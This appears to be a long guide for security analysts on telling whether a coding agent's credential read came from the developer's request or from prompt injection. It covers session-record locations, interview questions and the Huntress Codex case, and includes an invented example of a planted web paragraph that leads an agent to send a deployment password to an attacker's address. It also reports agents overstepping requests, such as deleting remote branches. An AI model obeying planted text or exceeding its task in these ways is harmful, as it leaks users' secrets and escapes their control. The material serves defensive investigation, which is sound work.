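Huntress' *Codex Red* describes an investigation in which analysts distinguished an agent's commands from an intruder's. The security company's software was installed on a Linux machine during a compromise and immediately raised a series of alerts. Some came from Codex, which the machine's legitimate user was running to find out why the system was behaving strangely. The others came from malicious activity, which the analysts traced to several separate attackers. The attackers had caused the problems that the user was investigating with Codex, so an analyst who attributed a few alerts to Codex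 and closed the rest would have missed the intrusion. But the attackers were acting separately from the agent, so the case offers no method for telling a request from an injection inside the agent's own session.

### Whether the secret leaves the machine

A critic could accept the argument about a single event but object that analysts rarely look at one event alone. An attacker has to get the password off the laptop, so the analyst should check what the agent does in the minutes after reading it. If the agent sends the password to a stranger, the evidence no longer fits a developer's request as well as it fits an attack.

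This objection is largely correct. A window of several events shows a sequence of commands, and an attacker's sequence is more likely than a single command to include something the developer's task didn't require. The strongest sign of an attack is that the same agent, soon after reading the credential, runs a command that sends data to an address unconnected with the project. A request to fix a deployment would rarely produce such a command.

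A suspicious transfer is a good reason to escalate, but the lack of one adds only modest reassurance. Suppose an analyst can see a suspicious transfer after 60% of injected reads and 2% of requested ones (again, invented figures). Seeing one multiplies the odds of injection by 30, raising the earlier chance of one in 200 to about 13%. Seeing none multiplies the odds by about 0.4, lowering that one-in-200 chance to roughly one in 490.

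The first difficulty is that legitimate work also sends passwords. A deployment password is useful only if something presents it to a server, so in the constructed case a successful repair would probably send the password off the laptop. In July 2026, Elastic saw commands run under Claude Code post a user name and password to a public tunnel address, but could not tell whether this was an attack or someone logging in to their own application. The analyst therefore has to know where the password went and whether the task needed it there, as well as whether it left the laptop.

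The destination of network traffic can also mislead. The output of a tool call goes back to the model, so if the model issued the command, the record will normally show a connection to the provider shortly after the read, whatever led the model to issue it. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which stolen data left through the same Anthropic address that Claude Code normally uses. An analyst who treats traffic to the provider as safe could miss such a theft, but would have to investigate every session if that traffic counted as suspicious.

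EDR software is also better at recording that a connection took place than what went through it, and most of the traffic is encrypted. The analyst may be able to read the secret if it appears on the command line of a program that sends it. But if the agent software makes the request itself, or passes the data to a tool on another machine, the analyst may have only an address, a time and perhaps a volume of data, which a short password barely changes.

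Other injections never send anything to an unfamiliar address, because the planted step fits within the task. In Yao and colleagues' example, the agent registered the attacker's access key at the same repository service the user had named for the upload. An injected instruction could also have the agent write a password into a configuration file. If the developer then publishes the project to a shared repository, the password leaves in a routine upload under the developer's own command. That upload could happen the next day, and a search of the ten minutes after the read would then miss it.

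Some attempts are also blocked before any data is stolen, as the keychain dump under Cursor was. The analyst had no stolen data to trace but still needed to know where the command came from, because whatever prompted it might do so again on another machine.

File and network events from before the credential read may also show that the agent opened a newly downloaded repository or contacted an unfamiliar website. Either could have contained planted text, and finding neither gives an analyst some reason to think injection is less likely. But agents read outside material all day, and a file-open event shows only that the agent had access to the text, not that the text changed what it did. If the agent software fetched a web page itself, the EDR record may contain only the connection, and the analyst would need the page's contents to check whether it mentioned a password.

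An analyst should always check the agent's activity over the surrounding ten minutes, because a request and an injection can look different over that period even when the credential read is identical. This check only works when the attacker's aims require the agent to depart from its task.

### Human or agent, and whose instruction

Some published methods are meant to attribute activity on a computer to an AI agent, and an analyst could easily mistake that attribution for evidence of who gave the instruction. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) describes one such method, which uses Microsoft Defender's records, with Anthropic's Claude Cowork as the test case. Cowork is a desktop agent that can open applications, edit documents and run commands.

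The method deals with a real problem. Cowork acts under the user's own account and often through the user's ordinary applications. If it edits a document in Word, the EDR record names Word as the program that changed the file. Defender has no field that marks an action as AI, so the method gives each action a score and sorts it into one of five groups:

| Score | Group | What puts an action there |
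|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | Direct AI, local | Claude's own program, or another obvious sign of an agent, performed the action |
| 80–100 | Direct AI, network | An AI process connected directly to an AI provider or to Microsoft 365 |
| 50–79 | AI-mediated | Another program, such as Word or Chrome, acted on a file that Claude had touched, in the same session and close in time |
| 30–49 | Weak | Some signs of an agent, but too few for a confident attribution |
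| Below 30 | Background | Updaters and other routine activity, which the method suppresses |

The AI-mediated group is the most useful part, because a plain process tree could miss the connection between Claude and Word. Mistakes also seem most likely in this group, because a developer who opens a file by hand just after Claude has read it would produce the same signs. Security Risk Advisors say the model is probabilistic and won't always be right, but their post gives no error rates, so a score of 90 shouldn't be read as a 90% chance.

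Even a perfect version of this score would not show whether the credential alert came from a developer's request or an attack. Their post begins with the question of whether the human did something, the AI did it, or the human told the AI to do it. The five groups measure how strongly the evidence points to an AI agent, but they don't distinguish an action the user requested from one that the agent chose or that planted text caused. If someone adapted the method to the constructed alert, the keychain read would presumably score near the top because it ran in a shell that the agent had started. It would get the same score if the instruction had come from an attacker's web page.

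Security Risk Advisors warn that an attacker who manipulates a Cowork prompt benefits from the user's identity, and that an employee could blame the AI for their own actions. The score can help check the employee's claim because it bears on whether an agent was involved at all. But it could make a prompt attack worse if a team closes the alert because "an approved agent did this". When the score is high, the analyst should examine the agent's instructions next.

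Starting with EDR data makes sense because an AI vendor's logs come from the software under investigation, whereas EDR software separately records what happened on the machine. But that record doesn't contain the instruction behind a credential alert. To find it, the analyst has to ask the developer and check the agent's own records, neither of which is independent of the events.

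## What the developer asked for, approved and remembered

A developer who tells an analyst "yes, that was me" may mean that they asked for the action, that they approved it, that they could see it happen, or that they remember it. When people type commands by hand, these four facts nearly always go together. With a coding agent, each can be true while the other three are false:

- The developer asked for it. In March they scheduled a nightly job in which the agent tests the deployment password. The job runs at 2 a.m. in permission bypass, so nobody approves the read or sees it, and by November the developer has forgotten that the job exists.
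- The developer approved it. The agent asks to run `python3 setup.py` and the developer clicks yes. The script reads the keychain, which the developer never requested and the prompt didn't mention.
- The developer could see it. The agent decides to look up the password, and the command scrolls past on one screen while the developer answers email on the other.
- The developer remembers it. They looked up the same password by hand last week, and now they sincerely recall asking the agent to do it.

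"User confirmed" in a case file could mean that the developer asked for the action, approved it, had it on their screen or remembers it. The analyst should record these four facts separately and write "unknown" for any that haven't been established. In the constructed alert, the developer asked for a working deployment and remembers asking. Nobody knows yet whether they approved the password lookup or had it on their screen.

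### How far the command was from the request

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through messaging apps. They ran it on a Linux virtual machine and compared disk images from before and after each action to learn what traces the action leaves. They also offer a scale for judging whether the user asked for an action. It has four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. They call this step interpretive, and two investigators could reasonably disagree about a case.

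A developer who writes "fix the deployment" has not directly instructed the agent to look up the keychain item `deploy-prod`, because the message names no credential. If the deployment script uses that item, the lookup is derived from an ambiguous instruction, because the agent had to work out what fixing the deployment involved. If the agent instead searched the disk for any token that might work, it initiated the search itself.

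"Use my saved login" is a direct instruction to use a credential, and it covers the lookup if the developer has only one saved login for that service. If there are several, the agent had to interpret which one the developer meant. Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The instruction also doesn't cover printing the password, since the agent could have let the script collect it without displaying it.

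"Do whatever it takes" specifies no action, so nothing the agent does under it is directly instructed, although it sounds like the broadest permission of the three. Looking up the deployment password would still be derived from the request, but trying a colleague's credentials would be the agent's own initiative, even though the developer's wording encouraged it.

The action is indeterminate if the analyst can't find out what the developer wrote. Most credential alerts start there.

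For triage, the scale lacks a class for commands that come from planted text. The developer didn't tell the agent to run such a command, and putting it under "initiated by the agent" would hide the attacker. Gruber and Hilgert do tell investigators to trace each action to its origin, which might be a user message, a stored memory, a scheduled job or the agent's earlier reasoning. An analyst handling a credential alert should add outside text to that list and record the origin next to the class.

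### Whether a goal covers the means

Suppose the lookup was derived from "fix the deployment". People disagree about whether the developer thereby authorised it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Under Anthropic's rules for this mode, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

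The main argument for strictness is that people who name a goal often haven't thought about the means, and may not know what those means can do, as PocketOS found out with its domain-management token. A developer also can't pass on authority they don't have. If company policy bars a developer from accessing production passwords, they can't authorise the agent to read one, however they word the request.

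The opposing view is that a developer who delegates a task also authorises its ordinary supporting steps. People do use the tools this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to attribute each decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, which include the choice of commands. If developers had to name each command to authorise it, most of an agent's normal work would be unauthorised, and the label "unauthorised" would no longer help an analyst sort alerts.

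According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, the classifier by default lets Claude Code read a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep keys, and send a credential to the service it belongs to. It blocks Claude from printing a live credential into the transcript. The classifier seems to allow a use if the credential belongs to the task and goes only where it is meant to go, and an analyst could sensibly apply the same test. By that test, a request to "fix the deployment" authorises the script to collect its own password from the keychain, but not the agent to display it.

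If the agent in the constructed alert was Claude Code, auto mode's block on printing credentials should have stopped the command. The analyst can investigate the likely explanations, which are that the session was in another mode, someone had approved the command or relaxed the rules, or the classifier missed it.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated a message from the user as approval, even though it didn't cover the action. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. A tired analyst looking through a session for signs of consent could easily make the same mistake. The current rules are stricter, so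 telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch.

### What an approval is worth

Some developers did click "yes" on the exact command that raised the alert. That would settle the matter if people read what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse proposals when there is something to read.

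Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measured attention more directly. During a coding session, a single prompt showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers on their own laptops may well do better. But even if developers refused three times as often, most would still approve the command. Anthropic published the result to promote auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

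In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a developer known for careful code review read the approval prompt.

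Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 62% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. A developer who says "I would never approve that" is probably describing a rule they believe they follow rather than remembering what they approved.

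The prompts are partly to blame. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them and automatic approval in 80. The `python3 setup.py` prompt, which comes from that study, looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains.

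Even a person who understands a prompt may approve something the task doesn't need. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unneeded ones, and 12 of 34 let the agent read private messages. Yan distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person allowed it. An analyst needs to make the same distinction, because a developer can approve a command they never asked for, including one that came from an attacker's planted text.

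In many sessions, the developer did not click to approve the agent's action, so they have no approval to recall. As of June 2026, by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in permission bypass, and 62% of users had either used bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those figures predate auto mode becoming the default. Bypass may be less common now, but auto mode also skips most approval prompts.

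### Why developers do not remember

A developer who says "I don't remember" may have forgotten the command or may never have known about it. With coding agents, it is often more likely that they never knew.

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that users typically send about four messages per session, and that each message sets off around 10 actions, sometimes more than 100. A developer who recited all four messages would still leave out some 40 actions, most of them commands and file operations they never typed. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the developer less often has to think about what the agent is doing.

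The screen may not have shown the command for long, or at all. Anthropic's interface documentation describes tool calls and results that stay collapsed until the user clicks on them. Anthropic (2026) also added a Focus view, which shows only the last prompt, a one-line tool summary and Claude's final response. In Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, developers can send agents to the background and return when one needs an answer. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in only as needed. Subagents, which are helpers the main agent starts for part of a task, are even harder to follow. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said you can't really perceive what they are doing.

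Gruber and Hilgert found in OpenClaw's code that, with some models, it forwards only the final text to the user and withholds the details of tool calls, while the session file on disk contains both. Investigators should therefore distinguish the full transcript from the part that the user could observe. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs start without any new message and can write to their own session file. An analyst who finds the keychain command in a saved session knows that the agent ran it, but not whether the developer saw it.

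People are also poor at remembering who did what when they worked with an AI system. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, which is the case closest to using a coding agent, the odds of correctly attributing the sentence were 63% lower than when the person had done both alone. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time (a hypothetical figure) would be right about 77% of the time. The participants also overestimated their own accuracy.

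The study used writing tasks, and its participants had read the sentences, whereas a developer may never have read the command. An analyst also usually calls the developer within hours, not after a week. The study is still a good reason to distrust a confident memory of who chose a particular step.

### Asking the developer

The most useful answer is a yes with specific details, such as "I asked it to check the deploy password around two, because the server kept rejecting the login." The analyst can check the time, reason and request against the session record. The answer is strongest as evidence if the developer gives these details before the analyst mentions them. Even then, the developer may have pasted the wording of the request from somewhere else, and confirming the lookup doesn't mean they approved what the agent did with the password afterwards.

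Far more often the developer says something like "yeah, that was probably me, I was working on the deployment". This confirms the task but adds almost nothing about why the agent looked up the password. The developer would probably give the same answer whether they asked for the lookup, the agent improvised it or planted text caused it, because they were working on the deployment in all three cases. Closing the alert on this answer is a mistake, though it will look diligent because the file will show that someone called the developer.

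If the developer says no, the analyst needs to ask whether they are denying the request, the approval or the whole session. "I never asked for the password" could equally well mean an attack or an agent that improvised, and agents often improvise. "I wasn't using the agent at all" is much more serious. It suggests an intruder or a scheduled job that the developer has forgotten, and the analyst should quickly find out which.

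An honest developer would often say "I don't remember" whichever explanation is true, so the answer shifts the odds very little. It shouldn't count against the developer or as confirmation that they asked for or approved the action. The analyst can still ask what the developer does remember, which is usually the task they gave the agent.

Developers may also have reasons not to be fully truthful. Some may blame the agent for something they did themselves, which Security Risk Advisors call a "get out of jail free card". Others may claim responsibility for something they didn't do or request, which gets less attention but may be more common with credential alerts. A developer who was using permission bypass against company policy, or who just wants to get back to work, can end the conversation by saying "yes, that was me". The analyst can reduce both temptations by explaining that the call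 is about what happened to the password, but shouldn't promise that there will be no discipline if the company does discipline people over such things.

The wording of the question can do as much damage. "You asked Claude to check the keychain, right?" supplies the answer and makes it easiest to agree. Showing the command first also suggests an answer, but more subtly. Zindulka and colleagues explain that people who only weakly remember a source rely on cues such as familiarity. A developer who has just read the command, and who knows that the deployment needed a password, can quickly come up with a plausible reason they must have asked for it. This is an inference from research on other kinds of memory, but asking about the task before showing the command does no harm.

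The following questions keep that order. The analyst should ask the first five before showing or describing the command:

1. What were you working on between 2:00 and 2:30 this afternoon?
2. Which agents were running then, including any in the background or on a schedule?
3. What did you ask the agent to do, as close to your own words as you can manage? Did you write the message yourself or paste it from somewhere?
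4. Did the agent stop to ask you for anything? What settings was it using for approvals?
5. Were you watching while it worked? What could you see on the screen?
6. Here is the command that raised the alert. Do you recognise it?
7. What do you think it was for? Which part of that do you remember, and which part are you working out now?

The fourth question leaves out permission bypass because naming it may sound like an accusation. The last question makes it easy for the developer to say they are guessing, and a guess from someone who knows the project can still be useful. For example, they may know that the deployment script reads `deploy-prod`, which would make an innocent lookup more plausible.

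The analyst should question the developer on the same day if possible, and by phone or in person if an intruder might control the laptop, since a chat message could reach the intruder instead. The analyst should record the answers in the case file in the developer's own words, with the time of the conversation, before opening the session record, so that the record doesn't influence how the answers are written down.

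## Tracing a command back through the session record

After recording the developer's answers, the analyst can open the session record and look for the text that led to the command. Unlike the EDR record, the session record contains what the developer typed and, for some agents, what the agent read. The analyst first has to find the right file, because each agent keeps its records in a different place. Agents also differ in what they leave out of those records.

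### Where the records are

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) lists the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI leave on a computer. The security company SpecterOps built the Blacklight toolkit for both defence and authorised attack exercises, since an intruder would also find these files useful.

Kramer warns that locations and formats will keep changing, so an analyst should check the inventory against current documentation. Of the Claude Code folders in the inventory, `projects` holds the conversations. An analyst in a hurry would probably open `sessions` instead, but according to Anthropic's *claude directory*, that folder only holds one small file per running session, which Claude Code removes when the session ends.

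In the table below, `~` stands for the developer's home folder. The files have one entry per line.

| Agent | Main session record | What it holds | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session>.jsonl` | Messages, tool calls and tool results, with times | The setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves the whole folder |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/<year>/<month>/<day>/rollout-….jsonl` | Messages, tool calls, tool results and approval decisions, with times | `CODEX_HOME` moves the folder; archived sessions are in `archived_sessions`; some files are compressed |
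| Cursor | `~/.cursor/projects/<project>/agent-transcripts/…` | Messages and the inputs of tool calls | No tool results, and no time on each entry |

OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* confirms the `sessions` folder, and OpenAI's *Environment variables* page explains how to move it. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (2026) describes the dated subfolders and reports that each file name gives the time the session started. Codex reopens the original transcript when a developer resumes a session, so the record for a Thursday alert may be in Monday's folder. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026) mentions compressed files ending in `.jsonl.zst`, which an ordinary text search would miss.

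Codex's approval decisions show whether it requested permission during the session, which can help if the developer doesn't remember. The separate prompt list, `history.jsonl`, is less dependable. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says it exists only if the developer has history switched on.

Cursor records the least of the three. In a forum thread started by nerdimite, *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, a reply in the company's name says Cursor deliberately omits tool outputs because they can be very large. A user who posted *Richer agent transcripts + lifecycle data for observability (Langfuse / stop hooks)* in summer 2026 counted 87 entries in one conversation and found no tool results, message IDs or time fields. The only timestamp in the sample was in the text of the developer's message. Cursor logged the request for more detail but gave no date for a change. Kramer's toolkit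 recovers some timestamps from Cursor's chat databases in `~/.cursor/chats`, so the analyst should collect those databases too.

The record may also be on a different machine from the one that raised the alert. According to a reply in *Using chathistory on ssh sessions*, Cursor keeps its chat history on the developer's own computer even when they are working on a remote server. If the EDR software on a server raises the alert, the analyst needs access to the developer's computer to read the chat history.

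### Entries labelled "user"

An analyst who searches the entries with the role "user" for the developer's request may find that the developer did not type most of them. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* examined 88 Claude Code threads and judged that 86.7% of their 17,305 "user" entries were not plausibly typed by a person. Many were tool results, and others were reminders or skill instructions that the software had added. The threads all came from one person's history, so the share will vary, but Claude Code always saves tool results under the "user" role.

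Other agents cause similar confusion. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions that coding agents send to their models, found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also insert their own text into user messages. Even Kramer's parser at first counted agent and typed messages together, which inflated the totals for Claude Code.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a workable filter for finding messages a person typed. The filter removes tool results, system reminders and text added by hooks, then treats the remaining "user" messages as human. For Cursor, it looks for the time tag that comes with a typed message.

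This filter fails on a subagent's record. The main agent starts a subagent by writing it a task, and the software saves that task as the subagent's first "user" message. If that message asks the subagent to find the deployment password, the main agent wrote the request, possibly after reading an attacker's web page, but an analyst might conclude that it came from the developer. Gruber and Hilgert found the same arrangement in OpenClaw and advise investigators to attribute such messages to the agent that started the subagent.

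A Claude Code subagent's file is easy to confuse with a main session's because, as *Inside the subagent trace file* points out, the two look almost exactly alike. *What launched this turn?* recommends checking the `isSidechain` field, which marks an entry as a subagent's. Claude Code also keeps a `.meta.json` file next to each subagent's record, with the ID of the tool call that started the subagent. *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* tested 32 of these IDs and matched 30 to a tool call. In Codex, a subagent gets an ordinary session file whose header names the parent.

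The analyst should follow these links upward until they reach a main session and a message from the developer. This can take more than one step, because subagents can start their own subagents.

Searching downward, into the records of any subagents, is just as important. Anthropic explains that a subagent's tool calls and results stay in its own conversation and only its final message goes back to the parent. If a subagent ran the keychain command, the main record may not contain the command.

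### Copying the record

The analyst should copy the record before calling the developer, because the original can change, and should not open the copy until the developer has answered. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, resuming a Claude Code session adds entries to the same file, and the developer can also delete a project's records with one command.

One session file is not enough to trace a command, so investigators should also copy subagent records, prompt history, memory files (notes that an agent keeps for later sessions) and settings. The settings show which projects the developer had trusted and whether the agent had to ask before acting. *Investigating AI Tools and Modern Linux Intrusions* (Wake) recommends treating configuration files and tool-call records as evidence because they show what an agent was allowed to do and what it did.

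Some Claude Code sessions also have a scratchpad, a temporary folder outside `~/.claude` where Claude can write and edit helper scripts without asking. The operating system may clear it on restart, so the analyst should copy it before anyone reboots the laptop. With Cursor, the analyst should also save the web pages and files that the agent opened, because the record doesn't include their text and they may change.

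The copy in the case file needs its own protection. If a command printed the password, both Claude Code's record and the copy contain it in plain text. The same folders may also hold the agent's login tokens, in `.credentials.json` for Claude Code and `auth.json` for Codex. The analyst should leave those two files out of the copy unless the alert concerns them.

### Matching the alert to a tool call

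The EDR event gives the analyst a time, a command, and often a working folder. Claude Code's entries have similar fields. *claude session file schema* lists a timestamp and a session ID on every entry, and a working folder on some.

The process should normally start after the tool call and before its result. If the call waited for approval, the process may start several minutes after it. A difference of a whole number of hours probably means the EDR console and the session record use different time zones.

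The command in the alert will rarely match the one in the session record character for character, because the agent software wraps the model's command in its own. In one Codex alert published by Huntress, a shell loaded a saved snapshot of its settings and then started a second shell to run `curl`, which checked a web address on the same machine. Presumably only the `curl` command came from the model. The snapshot's path contained a long ID in the same format as the IDs in Codex's session file names, so searching the records for that ID may be the fastest way to find the right session.

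A developer may have several agents open, and two of them can run the same command. If the agents are in different projects, the working folder helps tell their sessions apart.

Cursor's entries have no timestamps, so the analyst has to match them to the process tree by order. If the record lists three commands and the process tree shows the same three in the same order, the match is fairly safe, and the EDR timestamps then show when each tool call happened.

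If nothing in the session record matches the command, the analyst should search the subagents' records and any other sessions that were open, then look for a tool call that started a program higher up the process tree. Someone may also have deleted or altered the record.

### Finding where the instruction came from

The analyst next searches the session from the start for the credential's name, which is `deploy-prod` in the constructed alert, and for the destination if the secret was sent anywhere. Searching works better than reading from the top because the developer wrote so little of the text. The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the latest request that *Hidden in Plain Sight* captured from each of five agents. Short search terms work best because the file format adds characters around quotation marks and line breaks.

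The analyst then labels the source:

| Label | Where the text was | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message | A typed message in the main session | A request, unless the developer pasted text from someone else |
| Repository file | Code, documentation or standing instructions in the project | Ordinary work if the file only uses the credential; possible injection if it tells an agent what to do with it |
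| Fetched page | A web page, online issue or other outside document | Possible injection, especially if the text is addressed to AI agents |
| Tool result | Other output, such as a log or a reply from an MCP server | Depends on who could have written to that source |
| Memory file | Notes that an agent saved for later sessions | The analyst has to trace the note to the session that created it |
| None | No earlier entry mentions the credential or the action | The agent's own choice, if the record is complete |

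The earliest mention of the credential may not be what led to the command. A deployment script can contain the name `deploy-prod` without any instruction to display the credential. Planted text might contain an instruction to look up whatever password the script uses, without ever naming the item. The analyst therefore also needs to search for the action, using words such as "keychain" and "password".

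A Cursor record leaves out everything the agent read, so the first mention of the command may be the tool call itself. In that case the right label is "unknown", because "none" would suggest that the agent had the idea on its own.

Gruber and Hilgert reconstruct earlier versions of memory files from the edits in an agent's session records. This method doesn't recover changes made in a text editor, so an analyst can't assume that the agent wrote every line.

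### Comparing the action with the request

Yao and colleagues compare a tool call with the user's request by checking the action, its target and any constraints. An analyst can do the same by hand. For the constructed alert, the analyst would ask whether repairing the deployment required displaying a password, whether `deploy-prod` was the password for that deployment, and whether the developer had set a limit, such as staying away from production systems.

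Sometimes the developer lets a document fill in part of the request. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in `bill.txt`. The file can supply only the payee and the amount. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to `standard.txt`, that file can supply the steps. Another file that `standard.txt` mentions can supply data but no new steps.

This is a sensible rule for triage. A developer who writes "follow the setup notes" has authorised the steps in the notes, but not instructions on a web page that the notes link to. The rule won't protect a developer whose setup notes came from an attacker.

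Finally, the analyst should look for the password's value in later tool calls, in files the agent wrote and in tasks given to subagents. Searching the protected copy is safest, because typing a password into a shared search tool may leave it in that tool's logs. The value won't always appear, because an agent can put a command's output into a shell variable and pass along only the variable's name. In that case, the analyst has to trace the variable.

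The analyst then compares these entries with the EDR software's file and network events, because the session record shows what the agent asked a program to do, but the program may have done more. Wake similarly notes that someone investigating an injection has to connect the planted instruction to its effect on the machine.

### The keychain alert, worked twice

The two session records below are invented examples. Both lead to the process event from the first section, with the same command, parent process and account.

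| Time | Requested | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The developer asks the agent to get a failing deployment working | Same |
| 14:02:31 | The agent runs the deployment, and the server rejects the login | Same |
| 14:02:48 | The agent opens `deploy.sh`, which takes its password from the keychain item `deploy-prod` | Same |
| 14:04:51 | The developer asks the agent to display the `deploy-prod` password, to compare it with the team's copy | The agent opens a web page about the login error. Among ordinary advice, an attacker has added a paragraph for AI agents that describes displaying the stored deployment password as a diagnostic step and gives an address for the result |
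| 14:05:09 | The agent runs `security find-generic-password -g -s deploy-prod` and receives the password | Same |
| 14:05:26 | The agent shows the developer the password | The agent uses its built-in web tool to send the password to the address on the page |

The alert is easy to match in both cases because its command and time agree with the tool call at 14:05:09. In both, a search shows that the name `deploy-prod` first appears in `deploy.sh`, a repository file with a good reason to use it. An analyst who stopped there would probably conclude, wrongly in both cases, that the agent had improvised.

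The second search, for the action, shows how the records differ. In the first record, the developer asked for the password 18 seconds before the command, so the analyst labels the source "developer message". The action and target fit the request, and the password went to the developer, the model's provider and the saved record. The developer said on the phone that they didn't remember mentioning a password, but they had forgotten sending the message.

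In the second record, the developer remembered correctly. They had asked only to get the deployment working, and the instruction to display the password came from a page the agent fetched. The target still fits the task, since `deploy-prod` is the right password for this deployment. Displaying the password fits poorly because the script could have collected it without doing so, and sending it to an unknown address doesn't fit at all.

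The address is the strongest evidence of injection, because it appears nowhere else in the session and the agent is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. If the agent had stopped before sending anything, the page would still be the best explanation, but the analyst should be less confident.

With Cursor, the injected record would list the page's web address but not the attacker's paragraph. The analyst would have to open the page, which might have changed since the agent read it.

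### A developer's agent and intruders on one machine

Huntress' analysts had to do this kind of matching on a Linux machine in March and April 2026. The machine belonged to a technology organisation, and a developer was using Codex on it to build two web applications.

On March 19 at 15:07, the developer told Codex that the fans were running very loud. An intruder had earlier installed a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses a victim's processor to earn money. Huntress thinks this happened in 2024. The miner had the name of a standard Linux service and had been running since the machine started. Codex suggested slowing down the processor, which quieted the fans and satisfied the developer, but the miner kept running.

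At 17:30 the developer installed Huntress' EDR software, and by the next day its analysts were responding to alerts. Codex had triggered some of them, including one for the `curl` command described earlier, which it had run to check one of the applications. An intruder looking for services on the machine could have run a very similar command. Another alert was for a `curl` command that downloaded a script from an outside server and passed it directly to a shell. Huntress attributed that command to a second intruder, Actor B, who installed another miner and programs that sell the victim's internet bandwidth.

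Meanwhile, the developer asked Codex for security checks, and Codex removed one of the miners. About an hour later, a third set of commands, which Huntress calls Actor C, ran a script that gathered 15 categories of data and uploaded everything to an outside server. The data included SSH keys, cloud credentials, API tokens and project `.env` files. Actors B and C used the same server address and may have been working together, so Huntress counts at least two intruders, not three.

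The analysts distinguished Codex's commands from the attackers' by reading its session logs and chat history and comparing the timestamps with the alerts. According to Huntress, prompts about setting up repositories and developing the applications showed that a legitimate developer was at work. The analysts also used these logs to explain the health check. Huntress considers it "essential" for this kind of analysis to know what the user had asked Codex to do, but found the review time-consuming.

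This comparison was probably most useful because the developer had asked for security checks. An agent checking a machine for intruders may look through scheduled jobs, running programs and sensitive folders, much as an intruder would, so the analysts needed to know which commands came from those checks.

Huntress doesn't publish the session logs or say how many alerts it matched to prompts, so outsiders can't measure how well the method worked. The intruders also used their own servers and scripts, which gave Huntress evidence that an analyst often lacks.

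The intruders came back on April 6. They tried to stop Huntress' software and deleted more than 40 log files, which left the analysts with the alerts and process history that the EDR software had collected. Codex's session records were in the developer's home folder, where an intruder with the developer's access could have deleted them too. An analyst who suspects an intruder should therefore copy these records immediately.

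On April 16, after someone had rebuilt the machine, malware from one of the same servers infected it again. The activity was consistent with an attack using React2Shell, a flaw in the web software React. One of the applications the developer had built with AI used a vulnerable version, so the intruder probably got in through it. Codex had helped to remove some of the malware, but the application was still vulnerable.

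### Tracing an injection automatically

AgentTracer, the program built by Yao and colleagues, automates much of this procedure. An investigator gives it an agent's logs and one suspicious tool call, and it then goes through five steps:

1. It finds the call in the logs and cuts out the section between that call and the nearest earlier user request.
2. It builds an intent graph. The user's request is the starting point, and each page, email or file that enters the session becomes another point. A tool call becomes an arrow, which starts at the material the agent's reasoning gave as the basis for the call.
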